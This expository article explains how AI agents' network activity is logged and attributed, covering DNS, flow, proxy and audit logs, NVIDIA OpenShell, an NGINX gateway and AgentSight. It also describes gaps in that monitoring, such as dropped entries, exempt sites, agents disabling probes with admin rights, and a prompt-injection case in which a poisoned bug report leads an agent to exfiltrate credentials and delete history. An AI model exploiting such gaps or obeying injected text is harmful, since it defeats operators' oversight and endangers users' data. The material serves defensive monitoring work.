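# Logging the network connections and API calls of AI agents

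## What is recorded when an AI agent uses a network

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or an API (application programming interface, the set of requests that one program accepts from another). The software around the model, called the *harness*, carries out the tool calls that the model writes and returns the results. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent and controls its environment. When an agent fetches a file, sends an email or changes a customer's record on another company's system, a program in the operator's environment opens a network connection. Firewalls, routers, name servers and the service it connects to can each record the connection.

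The harness usually keeps a record too, the *transcript*, which contains the model's inputs, outputs, tool calls and sometimes its reasoning. The transcript is usually the fullest account available, but it is kept inside software that the agent may be able to affect. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines agents like OpenClaw, a general-purpose open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and notes that such agents can install third-party extensions or modify their own code. A transcript from such a system is about as reliable as the harness that wrote it. Logs from a firewall or remote service do not depend on the harness, so an investigator or regulator who wants to know what an agent reached, when, and on whose authority needs these outside records, if only as a check. For *attribution*, establishing which agent run,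 user and credential caused a connection, the investigator generally needs both the transcript and outside records.

Network engineers had about thirty years of practice with such records before AI agents arrived. Cisco introduced NetFlow around 1996 to help its routers forward packets faster. The router made an entry for the first packet of an exchange and reused it for the rest. Cisco soon found better ways to forward packets, but the entries remained in use as a record of which machines had exchanged traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, later based its own standard on NetFlow version 9. Meanwhile, security specialists developed network forensics, a term usually credited to Marcus Ranum, which means capturing and analysing network events to find the source of an attack. They argued that an intruder who controls a machine can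 erase its logs, so evidence from elsewhere on the network may be all that remains. Some stored all traffic and analysed it later, which takes a lot of disk space, while others examined packets as they passed and saved selected details, which takes a faster processor. By 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a manual, *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, and most of its judgements about the value of each kind of record apply to agents with little change.

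### From a tool call to a connection

In the loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, the harness waits for an event, which may be a user's message, a timer, or a webhook (an automatic request that one service sends to another when something happens). It assembles a prompt from the event, the agent's instructions, stored memory, earlier conversation and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns structured text. If the text contains a tool call, the harness extracts the arguments, runs the tool, appends the output to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

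The model only writes a request, and an ordinary process on the operator's machine opens the connection. A network record can therefore at best identify a machine, a process or an account, never a decision. Where the model runs on a provider's servers, every turn of the loop also requires a connection from the harness to that provider. These calls can make up a good share of an agent's traffic, and their timing roughly shows an investigator when the agent was working.

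Suppose a retailer runs an agent, and an employee asks it to compare a supplier's new prices with last quarter's. The price list is a 4-megabyte spreadsheet in the supplier's online file store, which requires a valid credential. The retailer is the operator, and the supplier is the *receiving organisation*, whose systems the agent connects to. At 14:02:07 the model writes a one-line shell command to download the file over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. The harness runs the command in a container, an isolated environment on one of the retailer's machines, and the file arrives a few seconds later.

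### One download, seven records

To get the numerical address of the supplier's server, the download program looks up the server's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. If the container uses the retailer's own name server, that server can log the time of the query, the machine that sent it and the name looked up. The entry proves only that a program looked up the name, as the download may never have followed. A program that already has the address makes no query, for example because it kept the answer from an earlier lookup or because the model wrote the numerical address into the command.

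Next the program opens a connection, and a router on the path can produce *flow records*, which summarize traffic without including its content. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time interval and share a set of properties. Traditionally, these properties are the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. They describe traffic in one direction, so the download produces two records, one for a request of perhaps a few kilobytes and one for a reply of slightly more than 4 megabytes. If the sizes were reversed, the records would suggest an upload.

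Flow records also have gaps. Busy routers often sample only a fraction of packets, so byte counts are estimates and short connections can be missed. Routers have traditionally sent their records to the collector over a protocol that does not resend lost packets, so any record lost in transit is lost permanently. Address translation makes it harder to identify the machine behind a connection, because many internal machines share one public address. NIST warns that hundreds or thousands of machines may have used the apparent address of an attacker or victim, and that the analyst must check the translating device's log to find out which one did. If containers exist for only ten minutes, the analyst also needs a record of which container had which internal address at the time of the connection.

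The program and the server now set up encryption using Transport Layer Security (TLS). The program's opening message normally contains the server's name in plain text, because one address may host many sites and the server needs the name to choose which certificate to present. A sensor on the network path can log that name and the TLS versions and options the program offered. Some analysts use the pattern of options as a fingerprint of the client software, although critics have called such fingerprints inaccurate and easy to imitate.

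Many operators route traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that receives a request and makes it on the client's behalf. One download then consists of two connections, from the container to the proxy and from the proxy to the supplier. The *proxy log* can list the container, the destination, the time, the volume and whether the proxy allowed the request. A proxy that also decrypts the traffic can add the file's path and the server's response code. The proxy records only traffic that passes through it. NIST considers proxy logs particularly valuable where an organisation forces all its users' outbound traffic through the proxy, and points out that a connection that bypasses the proxy may leave little or no trace in the usual places.

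The supplier's file store checks the credential and records the time, account, operation, file name, caller's address and outcome in its *API audit log*. Of the records that come from outside the agent, this is the one most likely to connect a named file with a named account. The account is the one the credential belongs to, so if the retailer gave its agents a service account (an account for software, not tied to a particular person), the log contains that account's name. The retailer also has to ask the supplier for the log, and the supplier may not have recorded the event. Some services log changes by default but log reads only if the customer turns that on.

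A full packet capture is a copy of all the network traffic, so for this download it takes up more than 4 megabytes, while a flow record takes up a few dozen bytes. NIST ranks packet capture above every other network source for the amount of information it collects, but warns that it may include millions or billions of harmless packets with no indication of which ones matter. It advises using captures mainly to learn more about events that another system has already flagged.

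The last record is the transcript. It contains the employee's request, the exact command, the command's output and, if the operator keeps it, the model's reasoning. It is the only one of the seven records that could reveal what the download was for. It contains less about what happened after the harness ran the command. If the model had written a script that contacted twelve servers and printed "done", the transcript would contain the script and its output but not the connections. An investigator could infer the connections from the script if the addresses were in it, rather than in a file that the script fetched.

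| Record | What it shows | What it cannot show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS log | Time, the machine that asked, the name it looked up | Whether a connection followed; lookups through another name server | Operator, or an outside DNS provider |
| Flow record | Addresses, ports, protocol, times, byte counts | File, content, account; which site, where several share an address | Operator; cloud or internet provider |
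| TLS handshake data | Server name (unless the client hides it), versions and options | Path, content, account | Whoever runs a sensor on the path, usually the operator |
| Proxy log | Container, destination, time, volume, allowed or refused; with decryption, path and response code | Traffic that takes another route; without decryption, the request itself | Operator |
| API audit log | Account, operation, object, time, caller's address, outcome | Which run or person used a shared account; the purpose | Receiving organisation |
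| Full packet capture | Every packet; with the keys, the entire content | Content without the keys; which packets matter | Usually the operator, often for a short time |
| Transcript | Request, tool calls, printed results, reasoning where kept | Connections that a script opened without printing them | Operator, or the company that hosts the agent |

According to NIST, data from firewalls, routers and proxies is "usually of little value" on its own. It becomes useful when matched with other records. An analyst takes an address and a time from one log and searches the other logs for them, which works well if the clocks are synchronised and few other machines were active in that second. A *trace identifier*, a number that the harness attaches to every step of one task, makes the match more reliable because entries in different systems can be joined without comparing times. It helps only in systems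 that record it, and a supplier has no particular reason to record it in its file store.

### What encryption leaves visible

The content of a request or response is its *payload*. According to NIST, when a protocol encrypts the payload, monitoring devices along the path can see only the most basic characteristics of the traffic, such as its source and destination addresses. If the traffic runs through a tunnel, those addresses may be the tunnel's. An observer on the retailer's network could tell that a container contacted the supplier's file store at 14:02 and received about 4 megabytes, but not whether the data was the price list or the supplier's payroll.

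This limit matters most for large sites that serve many purposes. An agent that reads documentation on a code-hosting site and an agent that posts a password there both produce encrypted connections to the same host. An operator might notice a database upload from the size and direction of the traffic, but a password is only a few dozen bytes long, too small to stand out from the ordinary overhead of a request. To learn more, the operator has to record the unencrypted data in the program that sends it, at a proxy that decrypts it, or at the receiving service.

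Even the destination of a connection is getting harder to read. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku et al., 2026), a standard that the IETF published in March 2026, specifies a way to hide the server's name. The client prepares two versions of its opening message. The inner one contains the real name and is encrypted with a public key that the site's hosting provider has published. The outer one contains innocuous values and is sent unencrypted. An observer can tell which provider the client is connecting to, but not which of the provider's sites. Rescorla and colleagues acknowledge that the name can still leak through an unencrypted DNS query or an address that only one site uses. If the client also encrypts its DNS queries and the site shares its address with many others, a sensor on the path can record only the name of the hosting company and a byte count.

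Operators are better placed than outside observers on the network path because they control the client. For managed networks, the standard mentions switching the feature off by policy or intercepting and decrypting the connections. Switching it off works only if the client software honours the policy, and a program the agent has just written may not. Neither approach affects the receiving organisation's audit log.

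Decrypted logs also create risks. NIST notes that captures can expose passwords and the contents of emails to the staff who analyse them, and that storing this material for long may breach the organisation's own retention policy. The problem is larger with agents because their tool calls often contain credentials and personal data. In the companion report on agents to the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite Google's guidance that the logs become a target for attackers and need protection separately from the agent.

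### Inbound connections and tool servers

The retailer's agent opened an *outbound* connection, from its own environment to another system. Agents also receive inbound connections, which carry users' messages, webhooks and requests from other agents. In the systems that Pirch and colleagues studied, a gateway receives these events and filters them, for instance by a list of approved accounts or by a specific address for each webhook. The gateway's log is often the starting point for working out on whose authority the agent acted. If the supplier's system sends a webhook to announce a new price list and the agent downloads the file in response, only the inbound record or the transcript will show that the webhook, rather than an employee, prompted the download. A timer leaves no inbound record, so an agent that starts downloading at three in the morning with no visible prompt may be running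 on a schedule.

Instructions can reach an agent through outbound connections as well as inbound ones. A web page that the agent fetched may contain text that the model then treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. In the flow records, such an attack looks like any other outbound request with a reply. To find it, an investigator has to see what the page contained when the agent fetched it, using the transcript or a stored payload.

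An organisation that receives a request from somebody else's agent has to work out who is calling. An address and a self-declared program name are weak evidence, because the caller picks the name and may share the address with others. Bengio and colleagues describe a better method that is already in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent follows a standard for cryptographically signing its outbound web requests, so a receiving service can verify that a request came from that agent. Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for websites, uses parts of the same standard to verify signed agents. A service that logs the signature has solid evidence of which product called, but the company that runs the agent would have to identify the user behind the call from its own records.

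Much of this traffic now uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. A tool server offers functions, such as searching a customer database, and the harness calls them in a standard message format. The Model Context Protocol specification defines two transports and permits custom ones. With *stdio*, the harness and the tool server exchange messages as two processes on the same machine, so the call creates no network connection and does not appear in the network records described above. With Streamable HTTP, the call is a web request, outbound for the agent and inbound for the tool server. In both cases, the tool server may then contact a third system using its own address and credential. If the retailer's agent had fetched the price list that way, the supplier's audit log would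 have listed the tool server as the caller, and the retailer would have needed the tool server's log to trace the request to the agent.

The revision of the Model Context Protocol dated 28 July 2026 changed what such a log can contain. Under the previous version, a client opened a session, and the server could assign it a number that accompanied every later request, so anyone reading the log could group the requests. The revision removes both the session and the number, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and clients are advised but not required to identify themselves each time. The Model Context Protocol announcement explains that the aim was to let any of several identical servers answer any request. Individual log entries are now more informative, but to group them the operator has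 to add a trace identifier or extract the reference numbers that some servers include in the payload. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), a software company's notes on the revision, adds that the protocol's own logging feature is now deprecated and that requests use web headers for the method and name of a call. The headers should make it easier for a decrypting proxy to log which tool an agent used.

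### Why agents strain ordinary logging

An AI agent doesn't pause to read as a person at a browser does, so it can generate log entries much faster. For example, an agent that makes one tool call every five seconds makes 720 an hour, and a hundred copies make 72,000. Some of those calls may run scripts that open hundreds of connections each. NIST warned in 2006 that a burst of activity can fill the available storage and overwrite recent entries, and advised organisations to plan for peak use. Organisations can buy more storage, but it is harder to fix the problem of matching connections to the agents that made them. When forty containers behind one public address contact the same service within the same second, the time and address are not enough to tell them apart.

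Developers of conventional software write its functions, so they can decide in advance which events to log. An agent writes new code during the task, and nobody has put logging statements into that code. OpenClaw-style agents also use "skills", which are descriptions of how to achieve a goal. Pirch and colleagues stress that a skill does not fix a sequence of actions, because the model chooses the tools at run time and the same skill can produce different calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. The dependable place to record is therefore beneath the agent's code, in the operating system or on the network, where the record does not depend on what the agent wrote.

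If forty agents and two engineers share one service account, the supplier's audit log can be accurate in every line and still not show which of them made each request. Letting an agent use an employee's own login is worse, because the log then attributes the agent's actions to the employee, who may have been away at the time. The remedy is to give each agent, or preferably each run, a separate credential and to record who delegated the authority. Bengio and colleagues treat traceable identity as a principle in its own right. They recommend combining delegated authority, cryptographic authentication and infrastructure-level attribution because they consider no single mechanism sufficient.

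Monitoring also relies on knowing what is normal. NIST describes tools that build profiles of typical activity and flag deviations from them. If a payroll server normally contacts only a bank and a tax office, a connection to anywhere else is worth investigating. An agent with a research task has to find and visit sites that nobody listed in advance, so an alarm for new destinations will either go off constantly or end up switched off. An operator can make unusual connections stand out again by limiting each task to a short list of destinations, but this also limits what the agent can do.

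### Detection, investigation and compliance

People keep these logs for different purposes, which have conflicting requirements. For live detection, a program or an analyst has to read the entries within minutes, in time to stop the activity, and a few fields such as destination and volume may be enough. The resulting alert may be wrong, and the absence of an alert proves little. NIST tells analysts not to assume that an activity was benign just because no device reported it.

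Investigators start later, sometimes months later, with questions that nobody considered when setting up the log. They need detailed records and a long *retention period*, the time an organisation keeps a record before deleting it. NIST observes that no more data can be collected once the activity has ended. Some of the evidence also disappears quickly. Internet providers may keep their usual records for only days or hours, and open network connections are first on the list of things for an analyst to save from a running machine. If an operator deletes each container when its task ends, it has only what it had already copied elsewhere. Investigators also want the original logs, because software that merges logs from many sources converts them to a common format, which sometimes introduces errors or drops fields.

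Compliance means showing an outsider, such as a regulator, an auditor or a customer, that the operator kept the required records. For this purpose, the content of an entry may matter less than assurance that no earlier entry was removed. NIST suggests copying entries to a central server to limit the damage when a user tampers with a machine's logging. This helps against an intruder or a misbehaving agent, but not against an operator that wants to remove an entry, since the operator also runs the central server. *Tamper-evident* logs address that case by letting anyone detect a later change or deletion. Bengio and colleagues find that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions.

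A log can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for another. For example, a retailer that feeds flow records to an alarm and deletes them after a week may catch an agent's misconduct while it is happening, but will have no records to check if a supplier asks months later who took the price list.

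## Recording connections at a proxy: NVIDIA OpenShell and an NGINX gateway

An operator can record every connection its agents open by blocking all their routes to the internet except one through a proxy that logs connections. If the proxy also refuses some connections, the log includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Two published designs work this way. The first is OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in *sandboxes*, isolated environments that restrict which files, programs and network addresses an agent can use. The second comes from a blog post published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects. This design combines NGINX, a widely used web server and proxy, with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do.

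### How OpenShell closes the other routes

With many proxies, the operator puts the proxy's address in an environment variable. Most programs read the variable, but a program can ignore it and connect directly. OpenShell prevents this by running the agent in a sandbox that can reach the network only through the *supervisor*, a separate component that runs the proxy.

How OpenShell prevents connections from bypassing the proxy depends on the platform, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. With Docker and Podman, two common tools for running containers, it turns off networking in the agent's container and leaves only a private channel to the supervisor. A virtual machine gets no network device. On Kubernetes, OpenShell relies on a network policy that permits only the channel to the supervisor. A network plug-in has to enforce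 that policy, and some plug-ins ignore such policies, so NVIDIA tells operators to check theirs. If the plug-in ignores the policy, the sandbox loses one of its barriers against connections that bypass the proxy and its log.

### From a request to a log entry

Suppose the retailer's price agent runs in OpenShell and the harness runs the download command. The program, curl, tries to connect to the supplier's file store on port 443, the standard HTTPS port. Software in the sandbox catches the attempt and passes it to the supervisor, which checks the destination host, port and calling program against the operator's policy. The supervisor refuses the connection unless a rule matches all three, so a sandbox without any rules can't connect to anything.

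OpenShell's check on the calling program is unusual, because most proxies can identify a connection only by its source address. When OpenShell first observes a program that could authorise a connection, it computes a hash of the file, a short value that changes if the file changes. If the hash later differs, OpenShell refuses the connection. An investigator who finds `/usr/bin/curl` in the log can therefore be fairly confident that the agent didn't replace the file after OpenShell first hashed it. The field is less useful when the agent writes its own scripts, because the log records the Python interpreter as the calling program for every Python script.

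If a rule matches, the proxy looks up the host's address and checks that it doesn't lead to an internal system that the policy doesn't allow. It always blocks some addresses, including 169.254.169.254, where a cloud machine can fetch its own configuration and credentials. If the address passes, the proxy relays the connection and the supervisor writes a line to the log. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, the line contains the time, the decision, the calling program, the host and port, and the rule that applied. For a web request that the proxy has decrypted, another line gives the URL and the method (such as GET to fetch data or POST to send it).

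Each refused connection is also logged with a reason, and different reasons suggest different things about the agent. "No matching policy" may only mean that the operator forgot a rule. A failed DNS lookup could come from a host name that the model made up. An attempt to reach 169.254.169.254, where a cloud machine can get its credentials, is more worrying because an agent comparing prices doesn't need them. "l7 deny" means that the policy allowed the host but not the particular request, for instance because the agent tried to create something through an API it was only supposed to read.

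The proxy can also send the program the reason for a refusal, in an error message that NVIDIA designed to be readable in a transcript. If curl prints the message, the refusal appears in both the proxy's log and the harness's record, and a missing copy in either is a reason to look more closely. When an operator writes rules for individual requests, OpenShell by default logs violations but lets the requests through, so a log entry about a broken rule may describe a request that succeeded.

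### A sample entry

NVIDIA's *Observability Overview* includes the entry that results when curl tries to open GitHub's website from a sandbox with no rule for it. Without the timestamp and source labels at the front and the reason at the end, it reads:

```
NET:OPEN [MED] DENIED /usr/bin/curl(2187) -> github.com:443
```

OpenShell can also produce a longer version of the same entry in JSON, a text format that other programs can read easily. It follows the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared vocabulary for security logs, so an operator can search it together with logs from other products. These are the fields that matter most to an investigator, with the values from NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export*:

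| Field | Value in the sample | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| `time` | 1791996125789 (14 October 2026, 16:42:05 UTC) | When did it happen? |
| `device.container.name` and `uid` | `docs-deny`, 3949f6fc-… | Which sandbox did it come from? |
| `actor.process.name` and `pid` | `/usr/bin/curl`, 2187 | Which program tried to connect? |
| `actor.process.cmd_line` | `curl https://github.com` | What command started that program? |
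| `dst_endpoint.domain` and `port` | `github.com`, 443 | Where was it trying to go? |
| `dst_endpoint.ip` | 198.18.0.2 | Which address did the program use? |
| `action` | Denied | Did the connection go through? |
| `status_detail` | `transparent_tcp_policy_denied` | Why not? |
| `metadata.uid` | b885957d-… | Is an entry in another system a copy of this one? |

NVIDIA's sample log entry for an allowed connection has a field for the rule that permitted it, so an investigator can see which part of the policy to examine.

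The address in the sample, 198.18.0.2, belongs to a block reserved for testing network equipment, not to GitHub. The sandbox probably gave it to curl as a stand-in so that the supervisor could catch the connection. The host name is the field to search for, because the address wouldn't appear in an outside router's logs.

No field identifies the person the agent was working for. To find out on whose authority it acted, an investigator needs the records of the *gateway*, the component through which people create and manage sandboxes. The gateway records which user created a sandbox or changed its settings. It also logs the policy change when an operator approves a destination that the proxy had blocked. If employees sign in under their own names, the investigator can trace a connection to a user by matching the sandbox in the two sets of records.

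One web request can produce several records as it passes different checks, so counting log lines can overcount requests. OpenShell gives each request it inspects an identifier that all of its records share. It also returns the identifier to the client in a response header, so a harness could save it in the transcript. If the agent sends its own trace identifier, the supervisor records it as an untrusted link and does not use it to group records. Reusing an old identifier, accidentally or deliberately, therefore would not mix an agent's new requests into the supervisor's records of an earlier task.

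### Where OpenShell keeps its log

By default, the OpenShell gateway holds the latest 2,000 one-line entries for each sandbox in memory, and the supervisor writes the entries to daily files and keeps the three most recent files. The JSON records are off until the operator turns them on.

Neither copy lasts long, according to NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs*. The gateway loses its copy when it restarts or when someone deletes the sandbox. With Docker and Podman, the supervisor's files exist only in memory and are lost when its container stops. Kubernetes keeps them on a temporary volume and removes them along with the supervisor. Only virtual machines have storage that the host manages. If a retailer runs each task in a new Docker sandbox, deletes the sandbox afterwards and doesn't collect the logs elsewhere, it will have no connection log to check when a supplier later complains.

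New entries can push older ones out of the gateway's buffer even during a task. In NVIDIA's examples, an allowed web request produces two lines, one for the connection and one for the request. At 720 requests an hour, an agent would replace the entire buffer in less than an hour and a half. A script that opened a thousand connections could replace it in seconds, and the investigator might want the entries from before the script started.

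NVIDIA advises operators to send the entries to an outside log store. The sample JSON record is about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with about 140 bytes for the full one-line version. A hundred agents each opening 720 connections an hour would generate roughly 2 gigabytes of JSON a day, which is not much for a company that already runs a central log system.

OpenShell can lose log entries before they reach an outside store. The supervisor puts its console output in a queue of 1,024 lines and drops new lines when the queue is full, so that logging doesn't hold up the proxy. The programs that write the log files can also lose entries under load. The agents keep working and the proxy keeps enforcing the policy, but entries are most likely to go missing during a burst of traffic, when an investigator most needs them. The live log stream warns its reader when it skips entries. NVIDIA says that neither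 the files nor the stream is guaranteed to be complete, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a connection never happened.

An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs*, from April 2026, was more confident than the current one. It described log files inside the sandbox as the complete record and told operators to open a shell there to read them. The supervisor now owns the files, and commands run in the sandbox can't read them. This makes the logs better evidence because their integrity no longer depends on file permissions in the environment where the agent works. All of this comes from NVIDIA's documentation, not from an outside test, and the software is young. Its sample records have the version number 0.1.4.

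### The NGINX gateway

The CNCF post grew out of a conversation about OpenClaw with a conference attendee, who refused to put an agent on their network because nobody knew what it did. The post describes how to address this concern with a boundary built from parts that many companies already run.

NGINX handles both inbound and outbound requests for the agent. For inbound requests, it acts as a *reverse proxy*, which receives requests on behalf of a server. It decrypts each incoming user message or webhook and passes it to the agent. For outbound requests, it acts as a *forward proxy*, which makes connections on behalf of a client. Rules in iptables, the firewall tool built into many Linux systems, drop all other outbound traffic, so a program can't connect out without going through the proxy. OpenShell on Docker gives the agent's container no network, whereas this design provides a network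 and filters it, so the operator has to make sure the agent can't change the filter.

NGINX emits a *span* for each request. A span is OpenTelemetry's record of a single operation, and it contains the operation's start and end times and a list of attributes. A separate program, the OpenTelemetry Collector, receives the spans and can write them to an audit log or forward them to a monitoring system. According to NGINX's *Module ngx_otel_module*, the default attributes include the method, target, status code, request and response sizes, and the name the client program gave for itself. Operators can add other attributes.

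The span has no verified name for the calling program because NGINX runs outside the agent's container and receives only a network connection. If a browser, a package installer and a script written by the model all run in that container, their connections come from the same address. The client name each program sends may distinguish them, but any program can send a false name, such as curl's.

According to the CNCF article, the spans let an operator connect a user's message with the external calls the agent made in response. This is easy if the inbound and outbound spans share a trace identifier. NGINX can pass an identifier to the agent, but the agent's software has to attach it to the outbound requests. Otherwise, the operator has to match the spans by comparing their times.

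The author tested the design on a single-machine Kubernetes cluster with a consumer graphics card. The cluster ran NGINX, OpenClaw, the Collector and Ollama, a program that runs language models locally. The collected spans gave the author enough information to write rules about which sites the agent could use, and one configuration blocked everything except nginx.org and duckduckgo.com. The test shows that the parts work together and that the log is useful for deciding which sites to allow. The author doesn't report how many requests there were, what share of them NGINX captured or how much delay it added, and doesn't describe any attempt to get around the boundary. The claim that there is no second path therefore depends on the firewall rules being correct.

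### Reading encrypted requests

Most of an agent's outbound requests use HTTPS, so a proxy has to decrypt them to record anything beyond the destination. Without decryption, the client sends the proxy a CONNECT command with a host name and port. The proxy connects to that host and acts as a tunnel, through which the client sets up encryption with the host. NGINX Plus, the commercial edition of NGINX, has supported such tunnels since 2025, according to F5's *Secure and Harden Forward Proxies in NGINX Plus*.

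NGINX's *HTTP CONNECT forward proxy* includes a sample log line from one of these tunnels. At 10:46:27 on 1 December 2025, a client at 10.10.1.240, which identified itself as curl 8.7.1, connected to example.com on port 443. The connection succeeded, lasted 0.258 seconds and delivered 4,275 bytes. The line contains no path because the proxy had no access to it. The log would still contain only one line for this tunnel if an agent had made ten requests through it.

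The byte count in that sample covers only what the proxy sent to the client. If an agent uploaded a customer database through such a tunnel, the log line would show only the size of the server's short reply. To detect uploads, operators have to add the number of bytes received from the client to the log format.

*TLS interception* lets the proxy read the requests themselves. Normally a server proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that the client trusts. For interception, the operator creates its own authority and adds it to the client's trusted list. When curl connects to the supplier's file store, the proxy generates a certificate in the supplier's name, signs it with the operator's authority and presents it to curl. Curl accepts the certificate and encrypts its request so that the proxy can decrypt it. The proxy can record the decrypted request, and either blocks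 it or sends it to the real file store over a second encrypted connection.

OpenShell decrypts traffic by default and creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox. Microsandbox, another sandbox for running code, by default uses one authority for all the sandboxes on a machine and stores that authority's key on disk. This is convenient for developers, but anyone who steals the key can impersonate any website to every sandbox that trusts the authority.

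With interception, the retailer's log could contain the path of the price list, which would distinguish it from the payroll file on the same server. In OpenShell, the operator has to enable this level of detail. By default, the proxy decrypts a request and checks that it is addressed to the host the program connected to, but applies no rules to its method or path. For an ordinary web API, the operator turns on inspection by adding `protocol: rest` to the rule. The proxy can then restrict the requests, or allow them all and only monitor them.

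Whether decrypting traffic is worth the trouble depends on where the agent connects. Cloudflare's *Use TLS inspection* suggests that organisations whose controls rely mostly on host names may not need to decrypt most of their traffic. If an agent contacts only three single-purpose services, an investigator can learn nearly everything from the host names. If it uses a large code-hosting site, the investigator also needs the request's method and path to tell whether the agent was reading or publishing.

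Some clients don't work with interception. Programs that use *certificate pinning* accept only a particular key or certificate authority, so they break off the connection when they receive the proxy's certificate. Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* gives Windows, macOS and Chrome updates as examples, along with certain high-security mobile apps. OpenShell uses six environment variables to tell programs about its own authority, and these cover common tools such as Node.js, curl and Git. A program with a built-in list of authorities may ignore these variables and reject the proxy's certificate. Interception also causes problems with services that demand a certificate from the client, because the client's proof of identity reaches only the proxy.

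The usual remedy is to exempt the destination. In OpenShell, the setting `tls: skip` makes the proxy pass the encrypted data along without decrypting it, so the log records only the destination. An investigator needs the list of exemptions in force at the time, because otherwise they could take the missing request entries for an exempt site to mean that the agent sent it no requests.

### Keeping secrets out of the log

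An intercepting proxy handles, in readable form, every password, API key and document that its agents exchange with outside services. If it logged everything, anyone who gained access to the log could take the credentials for all those services. Leaving secrets out of the log is safer than removing them later, when copies may already be in backups and other systems.

OpenShell keeps the most important secrets from the agent by giving it a meaningless placeholder instead of an API key. When the agent sends the placeholder to a host and path that the key is meant for, the proxy replaces it with the real key. The transcript and the agent's scripts contain only the placeholder, so leaking them does not leak the key. The proxy can make the replacement only in traffic it decrypts, so an operator who exempts a site from interception usually loses this protection there. OpenShell still has to store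 the real keys, and that store needs at least as much protection as the log.

OpenShell's gateway does not log credentials or the bodies of requests and responses. The supervisor logs the sizes of inspected WebSocket messages (messages exchanged over a long-lived web connection) and its decisions about them, but not their text. In another product, NVIDIA turns off the logging of request bodies by default because they may contain secrets or personal data. The fields that operators do keep can still expose secrets, since web addresses sometimes contain access tokens and a command line may include a password that the model typed.

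Nobody can later recover content that the log leaves out. If the retailer's agent posted something to an allowed site at 14:10, the log would show that a POST request went to a certain URL, but not whether it contained customer data. One compromise is to store a hash of each request body. The retailer could then check whether the agent had sent a particular file without keeping a copy of everything it sent. The check fails if the agent compressed the file first or changed a single character.

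### Traffic the proxy never handles

Both designs record only what passes through the proxy, so they miss calls to local tool servers and any connections that remote tool servers make to other systems. OpenShell can detect some attempts to bypass the proxy and report them as high-severity findings. According to the CNCF article, a proxy is also one more component to secure and monitor. It is a single point of failure for the evidence too, since an intruder who controls it can alter both the traffic and the log.

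The proxy's log of connections to allowed services is accurate but incomplete. NVIDIA warns that every allowed destination is a possible way for data to leave. In the CNCF test, the agent could reach a search engine, and anything it typed into a query went to an outside company. Other services also make connections on a user's behalf. Many code-hosting sites, for example, run customers' programs on the host's machines. If the retailer's agent uploaded and ran a program there, the retailer's log would list a few permitted requests to the code-hosting site. The program's connections would start from the hosting company's network, so the retailer would have to ask that company for any record of where they went.

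## Linking connections to the agent's decisions: AgentSight

Suppose the retailer's proxy log records a connection from the price agent's container to an unfamiliar file-sharing site, and the transcript shows that the model ran a script called `report.py` a second earlier. The script may have opened the connection, but a background program in the same container could also have done so. To tell which, an investigator needs either a record of what the operating system did between the two events or an identifier that appears in both the proxy log and the transcript.

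The transcript alone often can't settle the question, because it omits connections that a script opened without printing them. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that some model providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, so the transcript shows the agent's actions without the reasons for them.

An attack can look harmless even in a complete log of an agent's actions. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a developer asks OpenClaw to summarise a project's bug reports. Hidden instructions in one report lead the agent to send the developer's cloud credentials to an outside server and delete the project's history. The log contains only ordinary-looking tool calls. To recognise the attack, an investigator has to connect the upload to the text the model had just read.

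### Observing both sides from outside the agent

AgentSight is an open-source tool that records the model's messages and the operating system's activity, then matches them. It uses eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a feature for running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *AgentSight*). An administrator attaches a program to an event, such as the start of a process, and the kernel runs the program whenever the event occurs. The kernel first checks the program and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and access memory safely (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-Warden*).

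AgentSight captures the model's messages by attaching probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL that the harness calls to send and receive encrypted data. The probes copy each prompt before encryption and each reply after decryption, so the operator doesn't need the substitute certificate that TLS interception requires. AgentSight captures the agent's actions with kernel probes that record new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter tracks which process started each new one and keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.

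Zheng and colleagues call these observation points tamper-proof, but this is true only while the agent has no control over the kernel. Cui and colleagues state this assumption for their own tool, which also uses eBPF. An agent with administrator rights on the machine could turn off the probes.

### How the matching works

Suppose the model's reply contains the command `curl https://files.supplier.example/prices.xlsx`, and the probes capture it at 14:02:07.12. At 14:02:07.31 the agent's shell starts curl, which opens a connection. AgentSight compares three things:

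- Process ancestry: curl's parent is the shell and the shell's parent is the harness, so curl belongs to the agent.
- Time: curl started 190 milliseconds after the reply. AgentSight uses a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Content: the web address in the reply also appears among curl's arguments.

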